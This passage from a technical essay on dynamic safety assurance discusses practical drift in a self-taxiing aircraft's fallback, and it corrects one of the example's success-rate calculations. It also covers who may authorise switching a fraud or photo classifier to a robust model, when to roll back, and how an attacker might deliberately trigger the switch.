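Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe an example in which an aircraft taxis itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a fallback is meant to switch the network off when it can't be trusted. The fallback works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Operators then delay it to keep traffic moving, and it fails in four of ten taxi runs, which lowers its overall success rate to 30 of 42, or 71%. The chance of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, although the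 official risk category is still "low". When operators also delay emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000. Safety engineers call this gradual loosening of protections *practical drift*, and it can continue for a long time before anyone sees an accident.

The figures are illustrative, and one step in the example is doubtful. It counts the other six runs as successes for the fallback, but it also assumes that the runway markings were hidden, which triggers the fallback, only in the four runs where it failed. On that assumption, the fallback was never used in the other six runs, and its overall success rate is 24/36, or 67%. A company can make the same mistake by treating a month without attacks as evidence that its robust model resists them. It can find out whether the model does only by testing it regularly against the newest attacks.

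Other trials have also been limited. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions a Boeing team that tested run-time monitoring in a flight simulator. *ACCESS* (2024) evaluates an underwater vehicle's assurance case from live sensor readings, but it looks for hardware faults, not errors by a learned component. The trials with the cone detector, the object detector in *CUBICS* and the taxiing aircraft all involved natural errors or faults. They show that the calculations can run on live or similar data, but not that the alarms would work against an attacker who knows about them.

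### Who may change the setting

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. The bank could let the fraud team's duty manager switch to the restricted filter for up to 72 hours, because it has already tested that filter and knows how many honest payments it blocks. The chief risk officer, who is responsible for the decision, would need to approve any longer change or any untested setting. The bank should enter each change in the decision record, with the reason for it and the evidence available at the time.

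A system that changes its own settings needs a justification for every setting it can reach. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an underwater vehicle that changes its own configuration. Its software checks each new configuration against the safety requirements and uses the result to complete the assurance argument. A company with an adjustable classifier could do much of this in advance by testing a few settings and blocking all the others.

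Without a tested alternative, the company has to wait for retraining. In the running example, the standard model costs 13.2 cents more per input than the robust one at an attack rate of 5%. At a million inputs a day, a three-week delay would cost about $2.8 million. That is more than the $1 million extra training bill in an earlier example, so it can be worth training a robust model before it is needed. The spare model will become outdated, so the company should retest it on recent inputs every few months.

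A company that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to retrain it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that such a company limit what attackers can do until it has a better solution. For example, the bank could temporarily lower the maximum amount for the kind of payment under attack.

### Going back

The company should decide in advance what would justify rolling back to the previous model. If it switches whenever the monthly count reaches 12 and returns whenever the count falls below 12, an attack rate of 1.2% would have it switching back and forth every few months. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a change in confidence persists for a minimum period or number of observations. That helps with the slow choice between models, but most phishing campaigns would be over before the period ended. For those, a short emergency switch that ends automatically is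 more useful.

If attacks fall after the bank switches to a robust model, that is weak evidence for switching back, because the robust model may have caused the fall. Fraudsters who have only moved to another bank may return once the standard filter is back in use. The bank could look for outside evidence that the threat has declined, such as arrests or a drop in similar attacks elsewhere. It could also bring back the standard filter for a trial period with larger audits, but it should first test that filter against any attacks discovered since it was last used.

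### When an attacker wants the change

Someone may trigger a switch to the robust model on purpose. Suppose a marketplace checks a million photographs a day, attackers normally alter 0.5% of them, and the marketplace switches to the robust model automatically when an audit finds 12 attacks. A dishonest seller who added about 7,000 altered photographs a day would raise the rate to 1.2% and trigger the switch about half the time. The robust model would then make about 128,000 more errors a day on other people's photographs, or about 18 for each photograph he altered. He could stop adding altered photographs as soon as the marketplace switched.

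The marketplace can make this harder by keeping the threshold secret, counting accounts as well as photographs, and requiring a person to approve the switch. That person should ask who would gain from the switch. If one group of accounts sent most of the altered photographs, blocking those accounts does less harm than changing the model for everyone.

The attacker's motive doesn't matter if the attacks continue and do real damage. At a true rate of 3% and k = 10, the marketplace loses less with the robust model. But if his photographs show ordinary, harmless goods, it loses almost nothing when the classifier gets them wrong. The marketplace should therefore raise the alarm only for altered photographs whose misclassification would cause harm. To trigger the alarm, the seller would then have to risk listing items that could get his accounts closed.
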